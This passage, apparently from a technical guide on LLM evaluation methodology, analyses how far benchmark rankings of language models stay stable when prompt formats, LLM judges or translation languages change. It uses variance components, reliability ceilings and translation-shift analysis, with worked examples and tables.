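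The GPQA results show that agreement also depends on which models an analyst compares. With the same benchmark, templates and judge, the correlation was 0.50 for the four open models and 0.90 for all seven. If these figures behave like generalizability coefficients, the variance between models was about equal to the error variance among the four and about nine times the error variance among the seven. The wider spread of scores among the seven models could alone explain the increase, as in the earlier recalculations. A correlation of 0.90 across a varied group is therefore poor evidence that similar models will keep their rankings when the format changes.

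Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions. On GPQA, it was the same for only 52%, so the model's answers really did change on nearly half of those questions. These checks don't show whether rankings changed, because each benchmark's sample covered only one model.

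Mehta measured scoring failures directly, using 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks in five formats. When asked to answer in JSON, a standard data format, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its outputs with the marks that usually introduce a block of code. The scorer could extract an answer from only 2.8% of Phi-4's outputs and gave the model an accuracy of 0.7%. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy varied by an average of 2.4 points across the five formats. An analysis of variance would show this difference between the models as a very large interaction between model and format, but much of it reflects whether the software could read the output.

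A scorer can also extract the wrong answer without any sign of failure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompt asked for a final line stating the chosen letter, but the scorer used the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the point. This error favored a fine-tuned model that wrote less, giving it a false gain of 29.8 points.

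The artifact argument is convincing for large drops that appear only with a rigid scorer. It doesn't explain the tokenizer effects that Rosenthal and colleagues found, or the answers that people judged to have changed.

### Results where rankings mostly held

Recent frontier models can have nearly the same accuracy across prompt formats. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school entrance exam. The prompts included one with no added instructions, one with an expert persona and one with a constrained answer format. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine pairwise tests of whether accuracy was the same to within two points under different conditions. The small models passed none of these tests, although their differences between prompts were not statistically significant either.

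However, the frontier models scored 97% to 99%, so a two-point margin is as wide as the full range of their scores. The result is good evidence that prompts don't change these models' scores much on this exam, but it can't show that their ranking is stable.

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarize 850 European Union legal documents with three prompts. More specific prompts raised scores fairly evenly across models, and the typical model's score range across prompts was about 14% of the spread in scores between models. On average, switching from one prompt to another reversed the order of 17 of the 105 pairs of models, or about 16%. Some models moved by up to seven ranks, mostly in the middle of the table, where scores were close, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate.

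Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 100 prompt variants. They calculated the difference between two models' scores under each variant, then tested whether the average difference could be zero. Most models had a clear place in the ranking. When they treated the subjects, rather than the prompts, as the sample, the rankings were much less certain.

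Those rankings are based on averages over 100 prompts, though. In the worked example at the start of this section, averaging over 100 formats would give a reliability of 4/(4 + 0.1), or 0.98, compared with 0.29 for a single format. Rankings based on averages can therefore be stable even when rankings from any one prompt are unstable, and most leaderboards use a single prompt.

### Why a small share of variance does not settle the matter

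In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed the uncertainty in an average MMLU score using four prompts, three models and 200 questions. The terms that involve the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance of the mean score, or 6.1% under a statistical model designed for right-or-wrong answers. These small percentages do not by themselves show that formats hardly matter.

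However, a ranking depends on the differences between models' scores, and question difficulty cancels out of those differences when all models answer the same questions. Prompts can therefore account for a small share of the total variation in scores but a much larger share of the variation that affects rankings. Anand makes the related point that Messing's approach treats the item as the object of measurement, whereas a ranking requires the system to be the object.

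The three models also had very similar scores, between 83.9% and 85.3%. For a score of around 85%, choosing 200 questions at random produces a variance of about 6.4 squared points. If that is most of the total variance, a 2.7% share of the total is roughly 0.18 squared points after averaging over four prompts, or 0.7 for a single prompt. If all of this came from prompts affecting the models differently, the gap between two models would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from prompt to prompt, close to the 1.4 points between the best and worst models.

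A large share wouldn't prove that rankings are unstable either, because a shift common to all models could produce it. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter and so caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

The interaction is more informative than either share. Messing estimated the model-by-scaffold interaction for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 17 models and six scaffolds. Its standard deviation was 3.5 points, so the gap between two models varies from scaffold to scaffold with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing included the interaction, the intervals overlapped for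 all 16 pairs.

### Choosing formats and crossing them with models

Reliability should be tested on the formats the figure is supposed to apply to. If everyone will use the same template and scorer, a figure from that template is enough. Someone who wants to apply a published figure to scores from a different template should test at least both templates, and preferably a random sample of reasonable alternatives. One way to draw the sample is to list the features that could vary, as Rosenthal and colleagues did, and pick perhaps ten combinations at random.

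Every format should set the same task and make clear what kind of answer the scoring requires. Messing's fifth prompt fails this requirement. It also helps to decide in advance whether to group prompts that include step-by-step reasoning instructions with prompts that don't, since mixing them increased the interaction about tenfold in Aali and colleagues' data. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones is an even bigger change. On A-OKVQA, Rosenthal and colleagues found almost no agreement between the rankings from the two formats (a Kendall's tau of 0.09), so a reliability figure for one can't be used to predict reliability for the other.

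Every model should answer the same questions in every format. If each model has its own format, nobody can separate the effect of the format from the model's ability. Developers who choose their own format can also pick one that improves their model's rank. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

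A small set of questions can make prompt formats seem to matter more than they do. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, compared 20 prompts on five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five samples, depending on the model and benchmark.

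A rough calculation shows how many questions are needed. Suppose 10% of a model's answers switch between right and wrong when the format changes, with equal numbers in each direction. The standard error of its change in score is then √(0.10/k) for k questions, which is 2.2 percentage points with 200 questions and 1 point with 1,000. For the difference between two models' changes, the standard error is about 3.2 points with 200 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000, so an apparent difference of 3 points on 200 questions could easily be chance.

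### Separating unread answers from changed answers

The analyst should keep the full outputs and record whether each one contains an answer that the scorer can read. A model's accuracy is then

accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

Suppose 98% of a model's answers are readable in one format and 80% of those are correct, for a score of 78%. In another format only 70% are readable, and 80% of those are correct, for a score of 56%. The whole 22-point loss comes from unreadable answers. If 98% had still been readable but only 57% of those had been correct, the score would also have been 56%, but the loss would have come from worse answers.

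This calculation can make accuracy among the remaining answers look too high if unreadable answers are more common on hard questions, for example because long responses get cut off. Rescoring the saved outputs with more flexible rules reduces this problem, but it can't recover answers cut off by a length limit, so those questions need to be run again.

It also helps to read a few dozen responses from each model in its worst format, including some that the scorer accepted. Counting unreadable answers would not have revealed the false 29.8-point gain, because the scorer had found a letter in the response, but the wrong one. Using a language model as the judge introduces its own errors, such as disagreement between judges.

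Whether to correct for unreadable answers depends on the purpose of the benchmark. Invalid JSON should count against the model if another program will process its output, but if the benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge of science, marking an answer wrong because its JSON is invalid is a scoring error.

### Calculating reliability over formats

The same formulas as before give the variance components and the generalizability coefficient, with formats in place of items and one average score for each model in each format. As with items, a single run leaves the interaction between model and format mixed with noise, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that separating them takes repeated runs. If every format is run twice, half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the noise variance. Subtracting this from the combined component for a single run leaves the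 interaction variance.

Repeated runs don't show whether the interaction depends on the particular questions. To check this, the analyst can split the questions into random halves and calculate how much each model's score changes between formats in each half. If a model loses five points more than the others in one half but no more than they do in the other, the interaction is probably due to which questions were chosen.

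The coefficient over formats still treats the set of questions as fixed. For a claim about other questions as well, the error has to include the model-by-item interaction. With k items and n formats it is

σ²(mi)/k + σ²(mf)/n + σ²(mif,e)/(k × n)

where σ²(mif,e) covers effects specific to one model, item and format, together with noise. Adding items doesn't reduce the middle term, so a very long benchmark in a single format can still rank models unreliably.

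A company with two new models can instead run both in ten formats and record the gap between their scores in each. Suppose the first model leads by 3 points on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the average gap is 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9. The first model is probably better on average over formats of this kind. But if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the second would score higher in about 23% of formats.

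The same gaps can provide a rough correction to a published reliability figure. Their variance is 16 squared points, or 8 for each model. If repeated runs show that 1 of those 8 is noise, the interaction is 7. Suppose the published study used one format and reported a reliability of 0.93 with an observed variance of 14, as in the first example. That reliability treats 13 squared points as real differences between models, but 7 of them may be interaction. The remaining 6 give a reliability over formats of 6/14, or 0.43. This estimate is weak because it rests on one pair of models, and it assumes that shifts between formats varied as much among the calibration models as they do among the new ones.

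## Checking reliability across scorers

A multiple-choice benchmark needs only an answer key, but essays, summaries and advice need a grader. Evaluators usually use another language model, called a judge. A reliability figure for these scores applies to a particular set of judges, as well as to particular models and items.

As with formats, a judge can change the ranking only if it scores some models more generously than others. The interaction between models and scorers, σ²(ms), measures this effect.

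In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then grade all five sets of answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores.

| Model graded | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
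| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini gave every model a higher score than GPT did, but the two judges differ mostly in how high they score overall. Qwen is a more serious problem. The scores it gave all fall within 0.15 points of each other, and it ranked itself joint first, although the other four judges ranked it last.

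An analysis of variance on this table gives a variance of about 0.44 for models and 0.33 for the interaction, which includes some noise. The reliability of one judge's scores is therefore 0.44/(0.44 + 0.33), or 0.57. Without Qwen and Llama as judges, it rises to 0.97, but much of that comes from the two weakest models. For the three leading models alone, the same three judges give a reliability of about 0.07. Three models are too few for a useful estimate, but the table shows why the value is low. The leading models are close together, and GPT put itself first while Gemini and Claude both put Gemini first.

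### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

Anand studied the same problem on a larger scale. Nine judges scored the responses of 42 systems on four sets of items. Each judge scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Six of the judges were current models, three from each of two vendors. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind that many published papers used, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider.

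With k items, n judges and r runs, the error variance that affects rankings is

σ²(mi)/k + σ²(ms)/n + σ²(mis)/(k × n) + σ²(e)/(k × n × r)

Here m stands for a system, and σ²(mis) covers disagreements specific to one system, item and judge. With a single judge, n is 1. As the number of items grows, every term with k in it shrinks toward zero, and only σ²(ms) is left. Reliability therefore can't exceed

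σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(ms))

This is the ceiling mentioned earlier. For MT-Bench with all nine judges, σ²(m) was 0.044 and the ceiling was 0.600, which implies that σ²(ms) was about 0.029. At 30 items, the terms that more items could reduce came to about 0.022, so

reliability = 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029 + 0.022) = 0.46

With 300 items the same figures give 0.58, and with 3,000 they give 0.60.

A study with only one judge would not reveal this ceiling. Like a study with only one format, it would treat the interaction as real differences between systems, and would report a reliability of (0.044 + 0.029)/(0.044 + 0.029 + 0.022), or 0.77. But the reliability is 0.46 for someone who will use another of the nine judges.

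Averaging over more judges reduces the interaction about as much as the formula predicts. Anand averaged the judges' scores in random groups of two and three, and the remaining interaction was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted size.

Anand estimates that an evaluator would need 25 of these judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 on MT-Bench with 30 items. So many are needed partly because 30 items are too few. A reliability of 0.80 allows an error variance of 0.011, and the interaction between systems and items accounts for 0.0095 of that, however many judges there are. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the same variance components imply that about five judges would be enough. Anand's advice to add judges before items is sound for a benchmark that already has plenty of items, but a short benchmark needs more of both.

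### How the ceiling moves with the panel

The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator might use. The next table compares all nine of Anand's judges with the six current ones. The last two columns show how many judges are needed to reach 0.80 with 30 items and three runs.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
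|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the four item sets pass 0.8 with the six current judges, and none do with all nine. The result for AlpacaEval 2 is uncertain because the 95% interval for its ceiling runs from 0.71 to 0.90. The Arena-Hard figures are the least precise because they come from only 17 items.

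Anand treats the six current models as the main panel because nobody assembling a panel today would deliberately choose a weak judge. This seems right, but the six come from only two vendors, so the higher ceilings may not hold for judges from another vendor. These ceilings also apply to the full range of systems, and would probably be lower for closely matched frontier models.

Human graders also limit reliability. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Anand measured the ratio of rater-system interaction variance to the variance between systems. It was 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, which implies reliability ceilings of about 0.75 and 0.60. For language model judges it was 0.07 to 0.13, which implies ceilings of 0.88 to 0.93. These results cover one aspect of one old summarization task, so they are not a general comparison of people and models, but they do show that replacing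 a language model judge with a single human expert would not necessarily remove the ceiling.

### How the ceiling moves with the scoring method

Anand first used one general scoring guide, or rubric, for all four item sets, then rescored MT-Bench with its own template. This template has a scale from 1 to 10 and includes reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges that the two versions shared, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.80 at 30 items fell from 18 to 3. (It is a coincidence that this ceiling matches the one for six judges with the general rubric.)

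The template changed the wording, the scale and the reference answers at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. There is some evidence that the scale matters. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, had seven judges rate the naturalness of dialogue responses. The judges' reliabilities ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions mostly made the judges less sensitive to small changes in the wording of the prompt.

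Those reliabilities measure how well one judge separates individual responses, so they aren't comparable with Anand's ceilings. They also depend on how much the responses differ in quality. Choi and colleagues treat a value below 0.7 as a sign of a fundamentally limited judge, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects to this reading. In its simulations, a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% had a KR-20 ranging from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how varied the responses were.

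A larger change is to have judges compare two responses instead of scoring one. Four judges did this in Anand's pairwise test, described earlier. After averaging over the two presentation orders, the variance between systems was 0.0801 and the variance from their interaction with judges was only 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986. The estimate comes from 11 systems, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is above every ceiling Anand found with the general rubric.

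A high ceiling means only that adding items to a pairwise test would keep helping, so a short test can still be imprecise. With one judge and 30 items, the minimum detectable difference between two systems' win rates was 19.1 percentage points, and with 500 items it was still 10.1.

Pairwise judging also introduces error from the order in which the judge sees the answers. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. If one laboratory always shows its own system first and another always shows it second, their win rates are not comparable. Using the same order for every system would not fully solve this, because the advantage varied across systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Some of that variation is probably chance, because there were few items. Running both orders and averaging the results removes the problem but requires twice as many judgments.

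Pairwise judges may also be easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding features that appealed to the judge without improving the response flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for absolute scores. But absolute scoring has order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges tend to prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric, and that when one prompt covers several criteria, the order of the criteria changes the scores.

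### Errors that judges share

The ceiling measures disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a mistake they all make. If every judge prefers long answers, a wordy system scores higher with all of them, and the advantage becomes part of σ²(m). In Anand's data, response length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks.

Judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine judges with correct labels for about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier for related models, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten was equivalent to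 about 3.5 independent judges, and found that using different model families did not eliminate the shared errors.

This is consistent with Anand's result that averaging judges works as predicted, because the two findings are about different errors. Averaging reduces the errors on which judges differ but not the errors they share. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with human experts (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The judges' top three systems included only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 19% expected by chance.

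Asking the same judge several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes from repeated runs of one small judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. The extra votes added little because errors in repeated runs of the Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97.

A judge's consistency from run to run also isn't evidence that it is fair. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use with test-retest reliability above 0.95 and severe position bias. A judge that always prefers the first answer will repeat its verdicts perfectly. Better judges have less of this bias but still have some. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% for the much more accurate MiniMax-M2.7.

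The remedy is to have human experts label some of the responses and compare the judges with those labels. Agreement among the judges can't replace this comparison.

### When the level of the score matters

Messing analyzed AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's response is safe. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts, under several wordings of the instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the interaction between items and judges accounted for another 16.7%.

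These percentages don't measure how well AILuminate ranks models. Messing estimates the average safety score over all 141 responses, whichever model wrote them. A strict judge lowers that average, so strictness counts as error. Anand estimates the difference between systems, and strictness cancels out of that difference if the same judges score every system. Suppose some models are safer than others, and two judges agree on every model's score while a third always scores 9 percentage points lower. Judges could then account for a very large share of the variance in Messing's analysis, but the model-by-judge interaction would be zero and Anand's ceiling would be 1.

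The item-by-judge component doesn't carry over either. An "item" in Messing's safety analysis is one model's response to one prompt, so the component combines a judge's harshness toward a particular model with disagreement about individual responses that has nothing to do with which model wrote them. Readers can't separate the two using the published percentages.

Anand's shares also have a different denominator from Messing's, because they describe a single judgment rather than an average over many. Noise between repeated runs accounted for much of the variation in individual safety verdicts but less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

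Which analysis to use depends on the decision. A developer choosing the safer of two models needs Anand's analysis. A regulator who requires at least 95% of responses to be safe needs Messing's, because changing the judge could turn a pass into a fail. In Messing's data, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would have roughly halved the standard error of the average, at nine times the cost. That result applies to those three judges, whereas AILuminate has, since version 1.2, used an evaluator that its developer trained for the purpose.

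A judge's generosity doesn't always cancel out when two models are compared. The judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* checked responses against lists of required points. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If one model covers 80% of the points and another covers 60%, this judge would give them about 82% and 64%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 18 because the weaker model omits more points and so gets more undeserved credit.

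### Testing the judges that will be used

The check resembles the one for prompt formats, with judges in place of formats.

1. Save each model's responses and have every judge score the same ones, so that differences between judges are not mixed up with differences between responses.
2. Include the judges that will actually do the scoring, and use at least two model families. Five open-weight judges in Anand's study disagreed about twice as much across families as within them. The same model from a second provider does not count as another judge, because changing the provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement seen between different models.
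3. Have each judge score at least some of the responses two or three times, to separate the three-way interaction from noise.
4. Confirm that the repeats are real. Anand's software at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which made the noise appear to be zero. The response identifiers revealed the problem. Identical text alone proves less, since a judge may really give the same answer twice.
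5. Count empty responses. Some of Anand's judges used up their output limit on reasoning and returned no score, so they dropped out of the panel without any error message.
6. For pairwise judging, run both orders and average them.
7. Calculate σ²(m) and σ²(ms) for the judges that will be used, and from them the ceiling and the reliability at the planned number of items.

Repeated runs are useful for this check but a poor use of money afterwards. Anand calculated the most precise way to allocate a fixed number of judge calls and found that running each judge once per item was best at every budget. For 360 calls on MT-Bench, the best design was 60 items and six judges.

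An evaluator who can collect only one judgment per response can still use several judges. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to questions in rotation, so that each judge grades an equal share of every model's answers. With five judgments per question, giving them all to one randomly chosen judge produced a different winner from the full panel's in 51% of trials. Rotating the five judges reduced this to 20%. Gemini led GPT by only 0.03 points in the average of the five judges, so the winner would be expected to change in some trials under any scheme.

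With only two new models, the evaluator can compare their scores judge by judge. In the table from Zhu and colleagues, four judges scored Gemini above GPT by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT scored itself higher by 0.47. Gemini's average lead across all five judges is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.13, so the full panel doesn't show which model is better. The three judges other than Gemini and GPT all scored Gemini higher, by an average of 0.16 points. Self-preference explained less than 5% of the interaction in Anand's data, so it may not matter much in general, but leaving the compared models out of the panel keeps it from affecting the result.

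If the judge used for a published reliability figure is no longer available, the calibration models' saved responses may still exist. The new judges can score those responses to give a new reliability figure for the same models and items, without rerunning the models.

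## Checking reliability across languages

Translating a benchmark changes the questions themselves, which a new prompt format or a new judge does not. A translated item can be easier or harder than the original, separate strong models from weak ones less sharply, or measure something else. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. One of the English problems asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version leaves out the "not", as Peter, Vilar and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025). A model that correctly answers the German question as written will therefore be marked wrong.

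### What translation does to tests for people

In 1999, Avi Allalouf, Ronald Hambleton and Stephen Sireci compared the Hebrew and Russian versions of verbal reasoning questions from Israel's university entrance exam. They used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which groups people by total score and checks whether speakers of one language do better on an item than others in the same group. About 34% of the items showed differential item functioning, meaning they were easier or harder in one language than overall ability or difficulty would predict.

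A panel of translators attributed the differences to word difficulty, item format, content and cultural relevance. For example, an analogy that uses a rare Hebrew word becomes easier in Russian if the Russian word is common. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), a panel rewrote 37 of the affected items. The difference between the languages shrank for 27 of them, significantly for 12, but grew for eight, so a corrected translation needs to be tested again.

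PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its organizers checked 77 national versions of the 2006 test in 42 languages, according to *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries* (Grisay, de Jong and colleagues, 2007). Checking doesn't catch every error, and a study of Mexico's version in *Research on PISA*, a volume of conference papers, found that the number of kinds of translation error in an item correlated with its difficulty. Reading tests are probably the most exposed to translation problems. Grisay, Gonzalez and Monseur note in *Equivalence of item difficulties across national versions of the PIRLS and PISA* that people often think translation quality matters more for the comparability of reading tests than for that of mathematics or science tests.

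The share of affected items in one test is a poor guide to the share in another, partly because larger samples of test-takers reveal smaller differences. One advantage of AI models as test-takers is that the same models can take every version.

### How well item statistics agree between languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested 102 models on MGSM in all 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 items from Global MMLU, a translated multi-subject exam, in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately for each language and, for Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas.

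They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language ranks the items identically. For difficulty in the one-parameter model, W was 0.54 on MGSM and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the subject areas of Global MMLU. These values look better than they are, because W doesn't fall to zero when the rankings are unrelated. With m languages it averages 1/m, or 0.14 for seven. A formula converts W to the average rank correlation between two languages:

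average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

For MGSM this gives an average of (11 × 0.544 − 1)/10, or 0.50. Individual pairs of languages range from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu.

Discrimination hardly agreed at all, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both benchmarks. The guessing rate was in between, at about 0.35.

A low correlation between languages could arise because 100 models are too few to estimate discrimination well. To check this on MGSM, Dhar and colleagues split their 102 models into random halves and estimated discrimination in each half, using a single language. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, with models in place of items, estimates from all 102 models would correlate at about 0.76 with estimates from another 102 similar models. If discrimination were the same in every language,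 the correlation between languages would also be about 0.76, but it was 0.10. So on MGSM, an item that separates models well in English may not do so in Thai.

Dhar and colleagues didn't run this check on Global MMLU, so there the low agreement might be mostly noise.

### How anchor items reveal a shifted item

The models may do worse on an item in Swahili because the translated item is harder, or because they know less Swahili. Psychometricians separate these two causes with anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both languages. PISA does this too, and the OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that PISA checks whether each item fits the same parameters in every country-and-language group.

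Dhar and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Estimate every item's difficulty in each language with the one-parameter model.
2. Rank the items by difficulty in each language, and take as anchors the quarter whose ranks vary least.
3. Use the anchors to put the English difficulties and those of another language on the same scale.
4. Calculate how far each remaining item's difficulty still differs from its difficulty in English.
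5. Test whether that shift is larger than chance would explain, with a correction for testing many items.

In this invented example, the anchors are on average 0.8 harder in Swahili, so the analyst subtracts 0.8 from the other items' shifts.

| Item | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Swahili | Shift | Shift after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
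| Anchor 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | |
| Item 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Item 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Item 4 got harder only because Swahili is harder for these models in general. Item 5 got harder by a further 1.2, so a model with an even chance of solving it in English would have a 23% chance in Swahili, even after allowing for its weaker Swahili.

On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of the tested items shifted significantly relative to English, with rates for individual languages ranging from 34% to 63%. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, but this was raised by Swahili, which had a rate of 69%. The other five languages averaged 24%.

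These are shares of the tested items, not of the whole benchmark. On MGSM, Dhar and colleagues set aside 63 anchors and tested the other 187 items, which by construction are those whose ranks moved most. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36% of all 250 items did.

### Whether the anchors can be trusted

Choosing anchors for their stability has a drawback, because the method can detect only shifts relative to the anchors. Suppose a clumsy translator makes 200 of the 250 items harder by the same amount. Those 200 would keep the same order of difficulty, so they would probably supply most of the anchors. After the correction, the 200 would look unchanged and the 50 good translations would look too easy.

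Subtracting a constant also can't correct a change in scale. If the models' answers are more erratic in Swahili, the one-parameter model estimates difficulties that are closer together, so items at −2, 0 and 2 in English might be placed at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two items then appear to have shifted by a full point, although the cause isn't specific to either of them.

A model's skill also differs between languages in ways that have little to do with the test. *Skill Issue* (2026) found that the amount of web text in a language and the language's script explain part of how well models do in it, and that the rest varies from model to model. The anchor method corrects for some of this by estimating each model's ability separately in each language, but it can't correct for skill that is uneven within a language. If the models were trained on a lot of Swahili news but little Swahili mathematics,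 the mathematics items will seem to have shifted in difficulty even if the translations are perfect. A flagged item's translation is therefore worth checking, but it may be fine.

The significance tests probably flag too many items as well. With 102 independent models, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best about 0.2, so a difference of about 0.55 between two languages is significant before the correction for multiple tests. If many of the models are related and the panel is equivalent to only 34 independent models, the threshold rises to about 0.95. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14, so many items would still be significant, but the figure of 48.3% is probably somewhat too high.

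Dhar and colleagues conclude that science and mathematics items are more stable in translation than others, because their difficulty rankings agreed better. But on Global MMLU, items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest rate of significant shifts in difficulty of any subject area (45.1%, against 23.5% for the humanities). Both findings can hold because rankings agree well when items' difficulties are far apart, even if many items shift. The technical subjects therefore still need screening.

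### Shifted items and shifted rankings

As with formats and judges, translation changes the ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. If an item gets harder for every model, that matters mainly when comparing a model's French score with its English score.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of five benchmarks. A translation error in an item was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. Removing the estimated effect of the errors changed the scores more than the rankings.

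The opposite can happen if the fault is in the scoring. Peter and colleagues ran 11 models on MGSM in all 11 languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, partly because the usual scoring script was written for English-style numbers, whereas French uses a comma for decimals. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

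In Bengali, the script often failed to read the Gemma models' answers because they used Bengali numerals. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2%, well below the smaller Gemma model's 74.0%. With both fixes, the 27B model scored 91.2% and the smaller one scored 85.6%.

An analysis of variance on the original scores gives a variance of 7.1 squared points for models and 21.8 for the interaction between model and language, which includes noise. A score from one language therefore has a reliability of 7.1/(7.1 + 21.8), or 0.25, as a measure of how models rank over all these languages. On the corrected scores, the interaction falls to 3.9 and the reliability rises to 0.61. More than half of the original interaction came from one number, Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali. About a third of what remains comes from what looks like a real weakness of GPT OSS 20B in Swahili, where it scored 81.2%, compared with at least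 94.8% in every other language.

Dhar and colleagues also used MGSM, so some of the shifts they found may come from the same mistranslations.

### Whether items chosen in one language rank models in another

Developers who shorten a benchmark in English may want to use the same short version in other languages. Dhar and colleagues tested this by using each item response model to choose half of the items, then comparing the ranking of AI models on those items with the ranking on the full benchmark. They fitted the item parameters on 80% of the AI models and ranked the other 20%. The table shows the median rank correlations between the two rankings.

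| How the items were chosen | MGSM, same language | MGSM, another language | Global MMLU, same language | Global MMLU, another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | – | 0.70 | – |
| By average accuracy | – | 0.954 | – | 0.879 |
| One-parameter model | 0.972 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.831 | 0.777 |
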